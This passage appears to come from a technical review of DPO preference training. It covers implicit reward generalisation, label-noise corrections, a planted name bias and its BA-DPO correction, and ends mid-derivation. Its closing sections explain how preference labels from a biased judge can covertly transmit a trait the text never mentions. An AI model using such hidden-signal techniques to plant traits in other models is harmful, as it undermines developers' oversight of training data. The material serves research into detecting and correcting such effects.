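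Discarding similar pairs is also disputed. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently, and its method outperformed two losses with added terms for the chosen response on Llama-3-8B. It is uncertain how much any of these changes helps in general. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original once the analysis corrected for the number of tests.

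### Implicit rewards on unseen responses

The implicit reward can be wrong about responses outside the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on the same pairs. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at worst.

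The gap between explicit and implicit reward models matters when developers use them to label new pairs. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label new responses. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Why should two models with the same data and the same loss differ? Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared how one training step on a pair changes the reward of an unseen response. They held the hidden states fixed to keep the algebra tractable. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state h at the end of the response, so the change is proportional to

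h(unseen) · [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ]

Hidden states largely encode meaning, so a new response becomes more likely if it is closer in meaning to the chosen response than to the rejected one, whatever words it uses.

For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the unseen response with a token in a training response. Terms from the chosen response count positively and terms from the rejected one negatively. Each term is the product of the two hidden states that precede the tokens, multiplied by a coefficient

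ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p(unseen token in the training context) − p(training token in the unseen context) + overlap

where the overlap adds up, over all tokens, the product of their probabilities in the two contexts. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and one other token 0.1. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If "Yes" is the chosen token, the coefficient for "Yes" itself is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, but for "Sure" it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Rewarding "Yes" lowers the reward of "Sure", because the two compete for the same place in the sentence. Under the same simplification, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward trained on one-token responses does no better than chance on tokens it has never seen.

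One test of the prediction used four handwritten responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, with agreement always labelled as preferred. Both kinds of reward model learned the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit models about 2%, which means the implicit reward reversed the preference for almost every one.

Results on ordinary data are milder. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs, on pairs with similar content in different wording, and on pairs from another field. For the UltraFeedback models, the reworded pairs used paraphrases of the test responses or translations into French and Spanish, and the other field was mathematics and code.

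| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New field | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New field | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was almost 10 points better when models trained on general conversation judged mathematics and code, but the paper does not explain why. This qualifies the finding of Lin and colleagues, who tested neither field. The two papers also report conflicting results on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, perhaps because they used different models and training settings. The weakness with new wording is better established, since theory predicted it and it appeared after both kinds of training.

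Chosen responses may tend to open with a stock phrase because one model wrote most of them. Each occurrence of this artefact adds a positive term for the same few tokens. A quality such as accuracy is expressed in different words in every response, so its terms have less in common. An implicit reward should therefore pick up repeated wording more readily than an explicit one does, and be less reliable at recognising the intended quality in new words. By the same reasoning, a learned bias towards one confident phrase need not extend to another. These are inferences from the mechanism, since none of these experiments planted an artefact.

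### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

The gap may also exist because the policy that serves as DPO's implicit reward model should also be able to write good responses, whereas an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

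Each prompt described a network, the chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response listed the same points in an invalid order. After Pythia-1B was trained on these pairs, its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of unseen test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. However, the trained policy wrote no correct routes when prompted to generate them, even for networks in its training data.

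The implicit reward depends on how much more likely the trained policy is than the reference policy to write a response, so it can rank responses correctly even when the trained policy almost never writes a correct one. To score every correct response 1 above every incorrect one at a beta of 0.1, a policy only has to multiply the odds of a correct response by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the reference policy would have written a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy writes one about once in 45 million. Its implicit reward reproduces the labels almost perfectly, but a user who asks for a route will in practice never get a correct one.

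## Experiments with noise and biases planted in the labels

Researchers can rarely tell from ordinary preference data how much of a trained model's bias came from the labels, because nobody knows the true preferences behind them. To avoid this problem, they can flip a known share of the labels, or generate labels from simulated annotators with known biases, and then compare the trained model's behaviour with the noise or bias they added.

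### Two corrections for random flips

Two modified losses try to compensate for labels that flip at random with probability e. With m for the margin, the losses on one pair are

DPO: −ln σ(m)

label smoothing: −(1 − e) ln σ(m) − e ln σ(−m)

rDPO: [ −(1 − e) ln σ(m) + e ln σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed label smoothing for DPO in 2023, under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). It treats every label as correct with probability 1 − e, so the best margin for a unanimous preference is finite, ln((1 − e)/e), just as it would be if labels had really been flipped at that rate. This prevents the model from becoming certain about a mislabelled pair, but it does not undo the flips and shrinks the preference a second time. If flipping one label in ten has already lowered a 73% preference to 68% in the data, label smoothing with e = 0.1 lowers the model's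 target to 65%.

The rDPO loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, subtracts the swapped-label term instead of adding it. A correct label survives with probability 1 − e and flips with probability e. Averaging the rDPO loss over these two cases cancels the swapped terms and leaves

[ (1 − e)² − e² ] / (1 − 2e) = 1

times the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. If a share q of the noisy labels favours a response, the corrected loss therefore aims for a share of (q − e)/(1 − 2e), which turns 68% back into 73%. For a true preference of 73%, the three losses have these best margins:

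| Labels flipped | Share in the data | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.18 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

rDPO gives exact recovery only if the developer assumes the right flip rate. If 20% of labels flip and the developer assumes 30%, it overshoots to a margin of about 1.7. On pairs with a single label, rDPO also keeps pushing the margin up however large it becomes, because it adds a constant to every weight. At a flip rate of 40% that constant is 2, which keeps the push at nearly full strength. Only contrary labels on similar pairs can hold the margin back. The theory in the rDPO paper avoids this problem by assuming that margins are bounded. Label smoothing pulls the margin back down once it passes the target, because the weight turns negative there.

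### Random flips in trained models

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on the film-review task from the original DPO paper. They kept only pairs whose sentiment scores differed clearly, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment scores were:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% flipped | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flipped | 0.83 |
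| IPO, 40% flipped | 0.82 |
| rDPO, 40% flipped | 0.99 |

DPO's score dropped to 0.72 after 400 steps, then recovered. The flipped labels also hurt reinforcement learning. PPO scored 0.78 with a reward model trained on them, and 0.94 when the reward model used the same correction as rDPO. Even with two labels in five wrong, plain DPO still learned to write mostly positive reviews, as the theory predicts. But sentiment is an easy case, because one simple property decides every label.

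The damage was less uniform in Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, who flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three preference datasets and trained two models of 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the results. For the dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, it compared the models with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. For Reddit summaries, it compared them with the dataset's chosen responses. Each cell gives the win rate with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped:

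| Model and dataset | DPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 91 / 86 / 83 | 87 / 84 / 83 | 91 / 89 / 88 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 70 / 68 / 66 | 68 / 68 / 66 | 75 / 76 / 74 |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit | 63 / 57 / 50 | 62 / 54 / 53 | 79 / 78 / 76 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 61 / 56 / 54 | 58 / 57 / 56 | 69 / 69 / 67 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51 / 46 / 45 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 56 / 54 / 55 |
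| Llama-2-7B, Reddit | 57 / 42 / 35 | 55 / 49 / 46 | 79 / 78 / 79 |

At the higher flip rate, DPO lost between 4 and 22 percentage points. The rDPO models lost less in every row, but they usually started lower, and on Reddit they still lost about 9 points, compared with a complete recovery on film reviews. These losses may occur partly because large models memorise individual flipped labels. With 20% of Reddit labels flipped, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. Random flips contain no pattern to learn, so extra passes should mainly help the model fit the mistakes one by one.

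Liang and colleagues also report poor results for label smoothing, including a win rate of 76% for Mistral on UltraFeedback with no flipped labels. These figures are doubtful because the label smoothing formula printed in their paper swaps the weights e and 1 − e, which would train a model towards the rejected responses. The swap may only be a misprint.

Their own method, ROPO, adds a second term to the DPO loss:

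[ 4α / (1 + α)² ] × [ −ln σ(m) + α σ(−m) ]

The new term is almost flat where the model strongly contradicts a label, so such pairs lose influence. On its own, the term is lowest when the model is certain of the response that most labels favour. Randomly flipping labels at any rate below 50% cannot change which response that is, so Liang and colleagues can prove the term robust to such flips.

This robustness comes from discarding the preference frequencies. With α set to 14, as in the experiments, the whole loss turns a 55% preference into a predicted 79%, and a 73% preference into 96%. That is useful if the minority labels are mistakes. But if a slight majority of annotators favours longer answers for no good reason, the loss exaggerates their bias in the implicit reward, and dividing by beta then exaggerates it again in the policy.

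ROPO also discards the fifth of pairs with the highest loss and creates replacements in which the model's own response counts as rejected. With no labels flipped, Mistral's win rate on Reddit summaries was already 16 points higher under ROPO than under DPO, so ROPO's lead in the table does not come only from handling noise. In an ablation on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, Mistral's win rate was 82.7% under DPO, 86.3% with ROPO's loss alone, 88.1% with filtering added, and 87.7% with the replacement pairs added as well.

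### Flips that follow a rule

Annotators make more mistakes on some kinds of responses than on others. They may, for example, misjudge long responses more often than short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, planted errors of this kind. They built a logistic model that gives each pair a flip probability based on features of the two responses, such as their average length and the difference between their lengths. They flipped every label whose probability exceeded 0.8, adjusting the model so that between 10% and 40% of the training pairs were flipped. Swapping the two responses does not change the features, so the rule determines which pairs have their labels reversed without favouring longer or shorter responses as such.

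The researchers trained Pythia-1B on two datasets and measured the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs with clean labels. One dataset was UltraFeedback. The other was HH Golden, a variant of Anthropic's dialogue data in which chosen and rejected responses differ markedly. Random flips at these rates would leave most labels on similar pairs correct, so accuracy need not fall far. A model that learned the flipping rule perfectly would instead reverse its ranking wherever the rule applies. If its accuracy on clean labels is a and the rule covers a share s of the test pairs, its accuracy would become a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s. The table sets DPO's results beside that prediction:

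| Labels flipped | HH Golden, measured | If the rule is learned | UltraFeedback, measured | If the rule is learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | – | 68.2% | – |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 53.6% |

The close match suggests that the implicit reward reproduced the planted rule almost completely, although the prediction assumes that the rule covers the same share of test pairs as training pairs, and the UltraFeedback run without flips used a larger training set. Label smoothing and rDPO, which assume one flip rate for all pairs, did not prevent this. With 40% of HH Golden labels flipped, accuracy was 61% with label smoothing and 57% with rDPO.

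The win r
ate of the models' text against the SFT model did not track the accuracy of the implicit reward. On HH Golden, flipping a tenth of the labels cut the win rate from 87% to 34%, while the implicit reward still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, the win rate never fell below 56%, even when the implicit reward was close to guessing. Xu and colleagues link the collapse on HH Golden to overfitting, which they consider more likely when chosen and rejected responses come from sources as different as those in that dataset.

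Their correction, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability eₓ for each pair and uses the loss

−ln[ (1 − eₓ) σ(m) + eₓ σ(−m) ]

When eₓ exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and the model trains on the opposite label. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO kept 98.8% accuracy and a 79% win rate on HH Golden. At the same flip rate on UltraFeedback, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 79%.

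The conditions favoured FA-DPO. Its estimator used length features, which also helped determine which labels were flipped, and the proof that it finds the right flip probabilities assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences. At a 20% flip rate, accuracy was at least 97% when the estimator had an initial phase of training, and between 77% and 85% when it did not. Labels that reverse for long responses could equally come from annotators whose tastes change with length, but FA-DPO is designed to treat the reversal as error.

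### A planted preference for names

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) provides early evidence that DPO is vulnerable to biased labels. Its method, reward model distillation, trains the policy to match the scores of explicit reward models. This performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data.

Ferrara and colleagues designed the most informative test of a shared bias. Their dataset, Signed-UltraFeedback, takes ordinary responses from UltraFeedback and adds a signature to most of them. The signatures use 89 first names from published studies of discrimination, each coded as female or male and as black or white. The researchers stress that the experiment tracks how a marker in the text passes through training and does not measure human prejudice.

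The 7,177 pairs are of three kinds:

- 2,887 pairs contain two different responses with the same signature or none, so only quality distinguishes them.
- 1,462 swap pairs contain one response twice, signed with names that differ in a single attribute.
- 2,828 mixed pairs differ in both the response and the name.

Sixty simulated annotators supplied the labels, four for each pair. Annotator k preferred the first response with probability

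σ( 0.5 × (quality₁ − quality₂) + θₖ × (attribute₁ − attribute₂) )

with one θₖ for each of the two attributes. Quality is GPT-4's score for the response out of ten, an attribute is 1 if the name carries it and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is the annotator's planted bias. The biases average about 1.0 for women's names and 1.1 for black-coded names, so a favoured name is worth roughly two points of quality. The annotators form three groups of 20. All three groups favour women's names to a similar degree, but they disagree about black-coded names. One group favours them strongly, one moderately, and the third leans slightly against them.

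Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the reference policy on responses with randomly assigned signatures, so that any bias in the final model had to come from the preference labels. They then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to all 89 names at the point where a signature begins:

| Model | Women's names, before | After DPO | Black-coded names, before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
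| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These are probabilities, and names can appear at different rates in generated signatures. The Qwen reference policy gave black-coded names a total probability of 0.52, but 79% of the signatures it generated contained one. Many of these names begin with the same few tokens, such as "La", and the sampling method discards unlikely first tokens, which removes many of the other names. The labels contained a mild preference for a group of names, but after DPO, three names (Latisha, Latonya and Latoya) accounted for 87% of signatures.

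### How the shift compares with the exact formula

Because the researchers planted the bias, anyone can calculate what a perfect fit would have produced. Swap pairs are the cleanest place to read the labels, since the two responses are otherwise identical. On these pairs, the side with a woman's name won with log-odds of 0.95 and the side with a black-coded name with log-odds of 0.70. The second figure is lower than the average planted bias because the groups' votes partly cancel. At the exact optimum, the policy's log-odds move by the label log-odds divided by beta, which was 0.1. For Qwen, the comparison is as follows:

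| | Women's names | Black-coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes on swap pairs | 72% | 67% |
| Shift in the policy's log-odds, exact optimum | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Shift in the policy's log-odds, after DPO | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Probability, exact optimum | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| Probability, after DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Implicit reward difference, exact optimum | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Implicit reward difference, after DPO | 0.33 | 0.46 |

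The last row multiplies the measured shift by beta and is approximate, since the probabilities are averages over 300 prompts. It implies that the implicit reward learned only about a third of the labels' bias for women's names and two thirds of their bias for black-coded names. On swap pairs, it would predict that these names get 58% and 61% of the annotators' votes, instead of the actual 72% and 67%. Yet the policy is far more biased than the annotators, because a small beta turns even a partly learned preference into a near certainty. The annotators chose a woman's name 72% of the time when all else was equal, while the model gives such names 96% of the probability.

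Training probably ended too soon to reach the exact optimum. It lasted 1,000 steps of 32 judgements, or about one and a quarter passes through the data. When Ferrara and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters, quadrupling the learning rate raised the probability of women's names from 0.95 to above 0.99.

Contrary to the formula, the attribute with the weaker preference in the labels shifted more. Tokenisation may explain this. Most white-coded names are a single token for Qwen, whereas most black-coded names are two or three, so each pair contributes more terms to the gradient. If tokenisation is the cause, how much of a bias the model learns in a short run depends partly on how many tokens express it.

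### A bias term outside the policy

The correction that Ferrara and colleagues propose, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), builds the annotators' bias into the model of how they vote. An annotator's perceived reward is the true reward plus θ if the response carries the attribute. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model leaves the derivation of DPO intact, because the extra term does not involve the sum over all responses, which cancels as before. The loss becomes

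−ln σ(m + b), where b = θ × (attribute of chosen − attribute of rejected)

and the weight of a pair changes from σ(−m) to σ(−m − b). Pairs in which the favoured name won therefore count for less, and pairs in which it lost count for more. Pairs whose responses share the attribute train exactly as in DPO.

Nobody has to supply θ. It starts at zero and training adjusts it together with the policy, but with a much higher learning rate. Afterwards developers discard it and keep only the policy. The simplest version uses one θ per attribute for all annotators. Another version adds an individual deviation for each annotator to the shared value. The results for the two models in the main experiment were:

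| | Women's names | Shift removed | Black-coded names | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO | 0.96 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Qwen, one shared θ | 0.55 | 89% | 0.61 | 81% |
| Qwen, with deviations | 0.54 | 91% | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama, DPO | 0.97 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Llama, one shared θ | 0.49 | 95% | 0.56 | 93% |
| Llama, with deviations | 0.49 | 95% | 0.55 | 93% |

BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. A separate judge model scored BA-DPO's responses about as highly as DPO's once the signatures were gone, so the correction did not noticeably weaken what the model learned about quality. BA-DPO also removed most of the bias from the implicit reward. In one Qwen run, DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out votes 9.5 percentage points more accurately on pairs that differed in an attribute than on pairs that did not. With BA-DPO, that gap was 0.5 points.

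The method corrects only attributes that someone declares in advance. When Ferrara and colleagues declared women's names but not black-coded names, the policy's probability for black-coded names stayed at 0.99. The declared bias shrank by only 28%, because the policy moved its signatures towards black women's names and so favoured women's names as well.

### The choice that the labels leave open

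The bias could settle either in θ or in the policy, and the loss has no preference between them. Suppose that annotators choose a woman's name on swap pairs with log-odds of 1. The implicit reward's own preference for the name and the bias term must then add up to 1, but any division fits the votes equally well. At a beta of 0.1, with a balanced reference policy, different divisions give very different models:

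| Preference in the implicit reward | Bias term θ | Predicted vote | Policy's probability for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 73% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.99995 |

The identifiability theorem in the BA-DPO paper generalises this. If a reward and a set of annotator biases minimise the loss, then adding a number c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from every annotator's bias gives another minimum. When only one response in a pair has the attribute, the two changes cancel. When both have it or neither does, the changes don't affect the difference between the responses. More labels don't help tell these solutions apart, because they all assign the same probability to every possible vote.

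The labels show how annotators' biases differ. When two annotators judge the same pair and only one response has the attribute, the reward difference is the same for both, so any systematic difference in their votes must come from their biases. The comparison also works for annotators who never judged the same pair, if a chain of shared pairs connects them. The bias that all annotators share remains unknown, because the votes would be the same whether the attribute makes responses better or everyone is biased towards it.

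Someone therefore has to choose how common the attribute should be. By default, BA-DPO keeps it about as common as it was under the reference policy, because θ learns faster than the policy. This depends on the training settings. In the runs with a small add-on, raising the policy's learning rate fourfold left θ at nearly the same value but reduced the share of the shift removed from 93% to 72% for women's names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded names. The default also preserves any bias the reference policy already had.

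Developers can instead set a target. If the policy currently produces the attribute with probability p and should produce it with probability t, the required change in implicit reward is

c = β × [ ln( t / (1 − t) ) − ln( p / (1 − p) ) ]

Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the biased Qwen models. Without using annotators, they took each model's own answers, signed them with pairs of names that differed in one attribute, and trained on both orders of every pair with a fixed offset in the loss. After they calibrated the offset, the average probabilities were 0.50 for women's names and 0.47 for black-coded names. The signatures the models generated were corrected less, and in one run 69% of them still contained a black woman's name.

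Choosing one half as the target is easy to defend for names, but much harder for answer length, which can be a real part of quality. As a third option, the paper suggests collecting a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased and using their votes to set the common level. This has not yet been tested, and someone would still have to decide which annotators count as unbiased.

### Individual annotators and groups

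In the table of BA-DPO results, adding 60 individual deviations changed the policy's probabilities by only about 0.01. A language model is given the prompt and the response but not the identity of the annotator who will judge them. If one annotator leans towards a name by 1.4 and another by 0.6, the policy can only learn a single preference that applies to everyone, which here is the average of 1.0. Any deviations the policy contained would have to depend on the prompt and response alone, so they would be equal for all annotators. Since deviations from an average add up to zero, each would have to be zero.

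The deviations are still useful for studying the annotators. The estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 and 0.98. On pairs that differed in the black-coded attribute, using these estimates raised the accuracy of predicted votes for Qwen from 65% to 75%. For the group that leaned against black-coded names, a single shared θ predicted votes no better than chance, while individual estimates were right 69% of the time.

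Methods designed for disagreement between groups did little to remove the shared bias. Group-DRO, which gives more weight during training to whichever group the model currently fits worst, removed between 4% and 18% of DPO's shift. On swap pairs, the three groups favoured women's names with log-odds of 1.01, 0.97 and 0.86, so any weighted mixture of them still favours women's names with log-odds of at least 0.86. At a beta of 0.1, that is enough to make the exact optimum prefer women's names with near certainty.

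Reweighting the three groups could in principle have cancelled the preference for black-coded names, since one group opposed it. That group's preference was weak, so with the other two weighted equally, it would have needed more than three quarters of the total weight to bring the vote to an even split.

EM-DPO, a method from Chidambaram and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each type of annotator. It failed to find the three groups and assigned 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators to one type. It removed 9% of the shift towards women's names. For black-coded names it removed 61% on average, with wide variation between runs, because its final mixture included a policy with the opposite bias. A user of that mixture would still get a biased policy, and the direction of the bias would depend on which policy answered.

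## Experiments in which labels carry a trait the text does not mention

Anyone who read the pairs in the signature experiment could have found the names, but labels can also follow a regularity that no reader would notice. In 2025 Anthropic described a model instructed to love owls in its system prompt, the text placed before a conversation. The model wrote only lists of numbers, yet a second model trained to imitate those lists showed a much stronger preference for owls. The researchers called this subliminal learning. The owl-loving model wrote the training text, so every number could carry some trace of the instruction. A preference label can carry much less of a trace, because it records only which of two responses won.

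### Number lists judged by a model that loves cats

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone can carry a trait that the text does not mention. They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. One copy, the student, had no special instruction and wrote all the text. A typical prompt gave it the numbers 796, 689 and 494 and asked for up to ten more. The student wrote five continuations for each prompt.

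The other copy was the judge, and it wrote nothing. The researchers computed the probability it assigned to each list under two system prompts, one telling it to love cats and one neutral:

score = ln P(list | told to love cats) − ln P(list | neutral)

A list with a log-probability of −31.2 under the cat prompt and −31.5 under the neutral one scores 0.3. The highest-scoring of the five lists became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. After DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, the student answered 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, with cat, lion, panda, penguin and phoenix as the options. The researchers repeated the experiment with lions and pandas as the judge's favourite.

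A change in the student's answers would not be enough to implicate the labels. As *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns, fine-tuning a model on any data at all is likely to shift its answers to questions about favourites. Magistrali and colleagues therefore trained another student on the same pairs with every label swapped. Drift caused by number lists in general should affect both students in the same way, whereas an effect of the labels should push them in opposite directions. They also trained a control student on pairs from a judge with only the neutral prompt, which preferred the most probable list to the least probable. The total effect in the table is the gap between the students with normal and swapped labels:

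| Judge's animal | DPO, normal labels against control | DPO, swapped labels against control | DPO, total effect | SFT, total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The paper gives no unit for these figures, which come from the normalised log-probabilities of the five answer options, averaged over the questions. They are most naturally read as percentage points of probability, but it is safest to treat them only as relative sizes.

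For cats and lions, reversing the labels reversed the shift, which is good evidence that the shift came from the labels. On 41 of the 50 questions for cats and 48 for lions, the student trained on normal labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels did. For pandas it did so on 26, about what chance would produce. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's preference for pandas was weaker than its preference for cats or lions. Their error margins account only for the number of questions, not for how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

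DPO had a larger effect partly because it trained on more data. SFT used at most 10,000 lists, only the chosen ones (or only the rejected ones for the swapped student), while DPO used three times as many pairs and learned from both lists in each. Running SFT before DPO raised the total effect for pandas to 4.5 but halved it for cats, to 6.6.

The abstract's claim that the transmitted traits strengthen over repeated rounds of training holds for SFT but not for DPO. In a second round of DPO, the trained students wrote new lists for the judge to score, and the total effect fell from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats, from 13.2 to 9.6 for lions and from 1.4 to 0.2 for pandas.

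### How much of the signal is in the label

The judge's scores determined which two of the five lists formed each pair, as well as which of the two was preferred. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five lists, so the judge supplied up to 4.3 bits per prompt, more than the single bit per sample that Magistrali and colleagues describe. Pairing the highest-scoring list with the lowest also widens the contrast. If scores follow a normal distribution, these two differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, about twice the average gap between two lists drawn at random.

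An additional experiment removed this selection. The student wrote only two lists per prompt, and the judge answered in text which one better reflected its "inner preferences", seeing them in both orders. The researchers also tried a judge that earlier training had already biased towards the animal. The table gives the share of questions on which the student with normal labels favoured the animal more than the student with swapped labels, so 50% means no effect:

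| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores five lists by probability | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Answers in text, biased by system prompt | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Answers in text, biased by training | 0% | 58% | 70% |
| Answers in text, biased by both | 2% | 84% | 62% |

The 0% in the second row is a strong effect in the wrong direction, since the student with swapped labels favoured cats more on every question. This fits poorly with the paper's interpretation that text-answering judges resist this kind of transmission. Both students also favoured cats more than the control did on most questions, so something other than the intended signal must have moved them, perhaps the drift that the swapped labels were meant to expose. The experiment changed both the selection and the way the judge gave its verdict, so we cannot tell which change mattered. It is still closer to how developers use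 LLM judges, and the transfer was unreliable.

Subtracting the neutral score also helped the original experiment. A judge's probability for a number list depends mostly on features unrelated to cats, such as whether the list looks typical. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that in their own set-up the subtraction would remove between 96% and 99.6% of the judges' effect on the training signal, leaving mainly the trait. They trained two small models by reinforcement learning on the judge's full score. They paired each run with one whose judge favoured a different animal, and compared how the two students' preferences moved. Of 48 combinations of model, animal pair, type of text and way of biasing the judge, 17 showed transfer after correction for the number of tests. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names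 by about 7%, and there was little sign of change in which animals the models named when writing freely.

Kim and Choi also found that when the student wrote invented words, the judge favoured those that shared letters with its animal's name. When the student wrote numbers, the judge slightly favoured larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal in its system prompt. These patterns mostly remained when the prompt told the judge to hate the animal instead of loving it, so they seem to come largely from the presence of the animal's name in the prompt. The scores of a judge told to love cats may therefore contain little actual preference for cats. The student turns a statistical trace of the name back into a preference because it responds to the name much as the judge does.

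### Why unrelated text can point towards a trait

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation of how this is possible. They treat a trait as the effect of a system prompt s, such as an instruction to love owls, and assume that a model's log-probabilities are approximately linear:

ln P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a vector that depends only on the system prompt s, and ψ(p, r) is a vector that depends only on the user's prompt p and the response r. Each has roughly 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible texts. The assumption implies that every system prompt affects every response through the same 10,000 or so dimensions, regardless of what either is about.

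The effect of an instruction s is then a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(no instruction). If v · ψ(p, r) is positive, the instruction makes response r more probable. This value is small but nonzero for almost any response, even one unrelated to the instruction, such as a response about household budgets when the instruction is to love owls.

For a preference pair, what matters is the difference between the two responses:

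score = v · [ ψ(p, chosen) − ψ(p, rejected) ]

Nobody has to find the vectors to compute this, because the approximation makes it equal to a combination of four log-probabilities:

score ≈ [ ln P(chosen | s, p) − ln P(rejected | s, p) ] − [ ln P(chosen | p) − ln P(rejected | p) ]

Suppose a model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −82 without the instruction, and −81 and −84 with it. The chosen response's lead grows from 2 to 3, so the score is 1. Multiplied by beta, this score is the DPO margin that the instructed model would have with the uninstructed model as its reference policy. A high score therefore means that the instructed model fits the pair's label better than the uninstructed model does.

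Weak scores can add up over many pairs, as weak regularities do in the gradient. Suppose each pair's difference vector has a length of 1 and a component of only 0.02 along the trait's direction. Over 25,000 pairs, these components add up to 500. If the rest of each vector points in a random direction, those parts largely cancel, leaving a remainder with a length of about 158. The sum then has a correlation of 0.95 with the trait, although no single pair has a correlation above 0.02. Real pairs also share other directions, such as helpfulness, which would lower this figure. Relatedly, Aden-Ali and colleagues expect preference pairs to work better than SFT data because differences between responses are more varied than the responses in an SFT dataset, which tend to point the same way, towards whatever the dataset was built to teach.

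To get from this sum to a change in the model, Syla and Li (2026), in *Lecture 20*, lecture notes on the work, add the hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(no instruction) and leaves ψ almost unchanged. The implicit reward of a response then becomes

implicit reward ≈ β × [ φ after training − φ before training ] · ψ(p, r)

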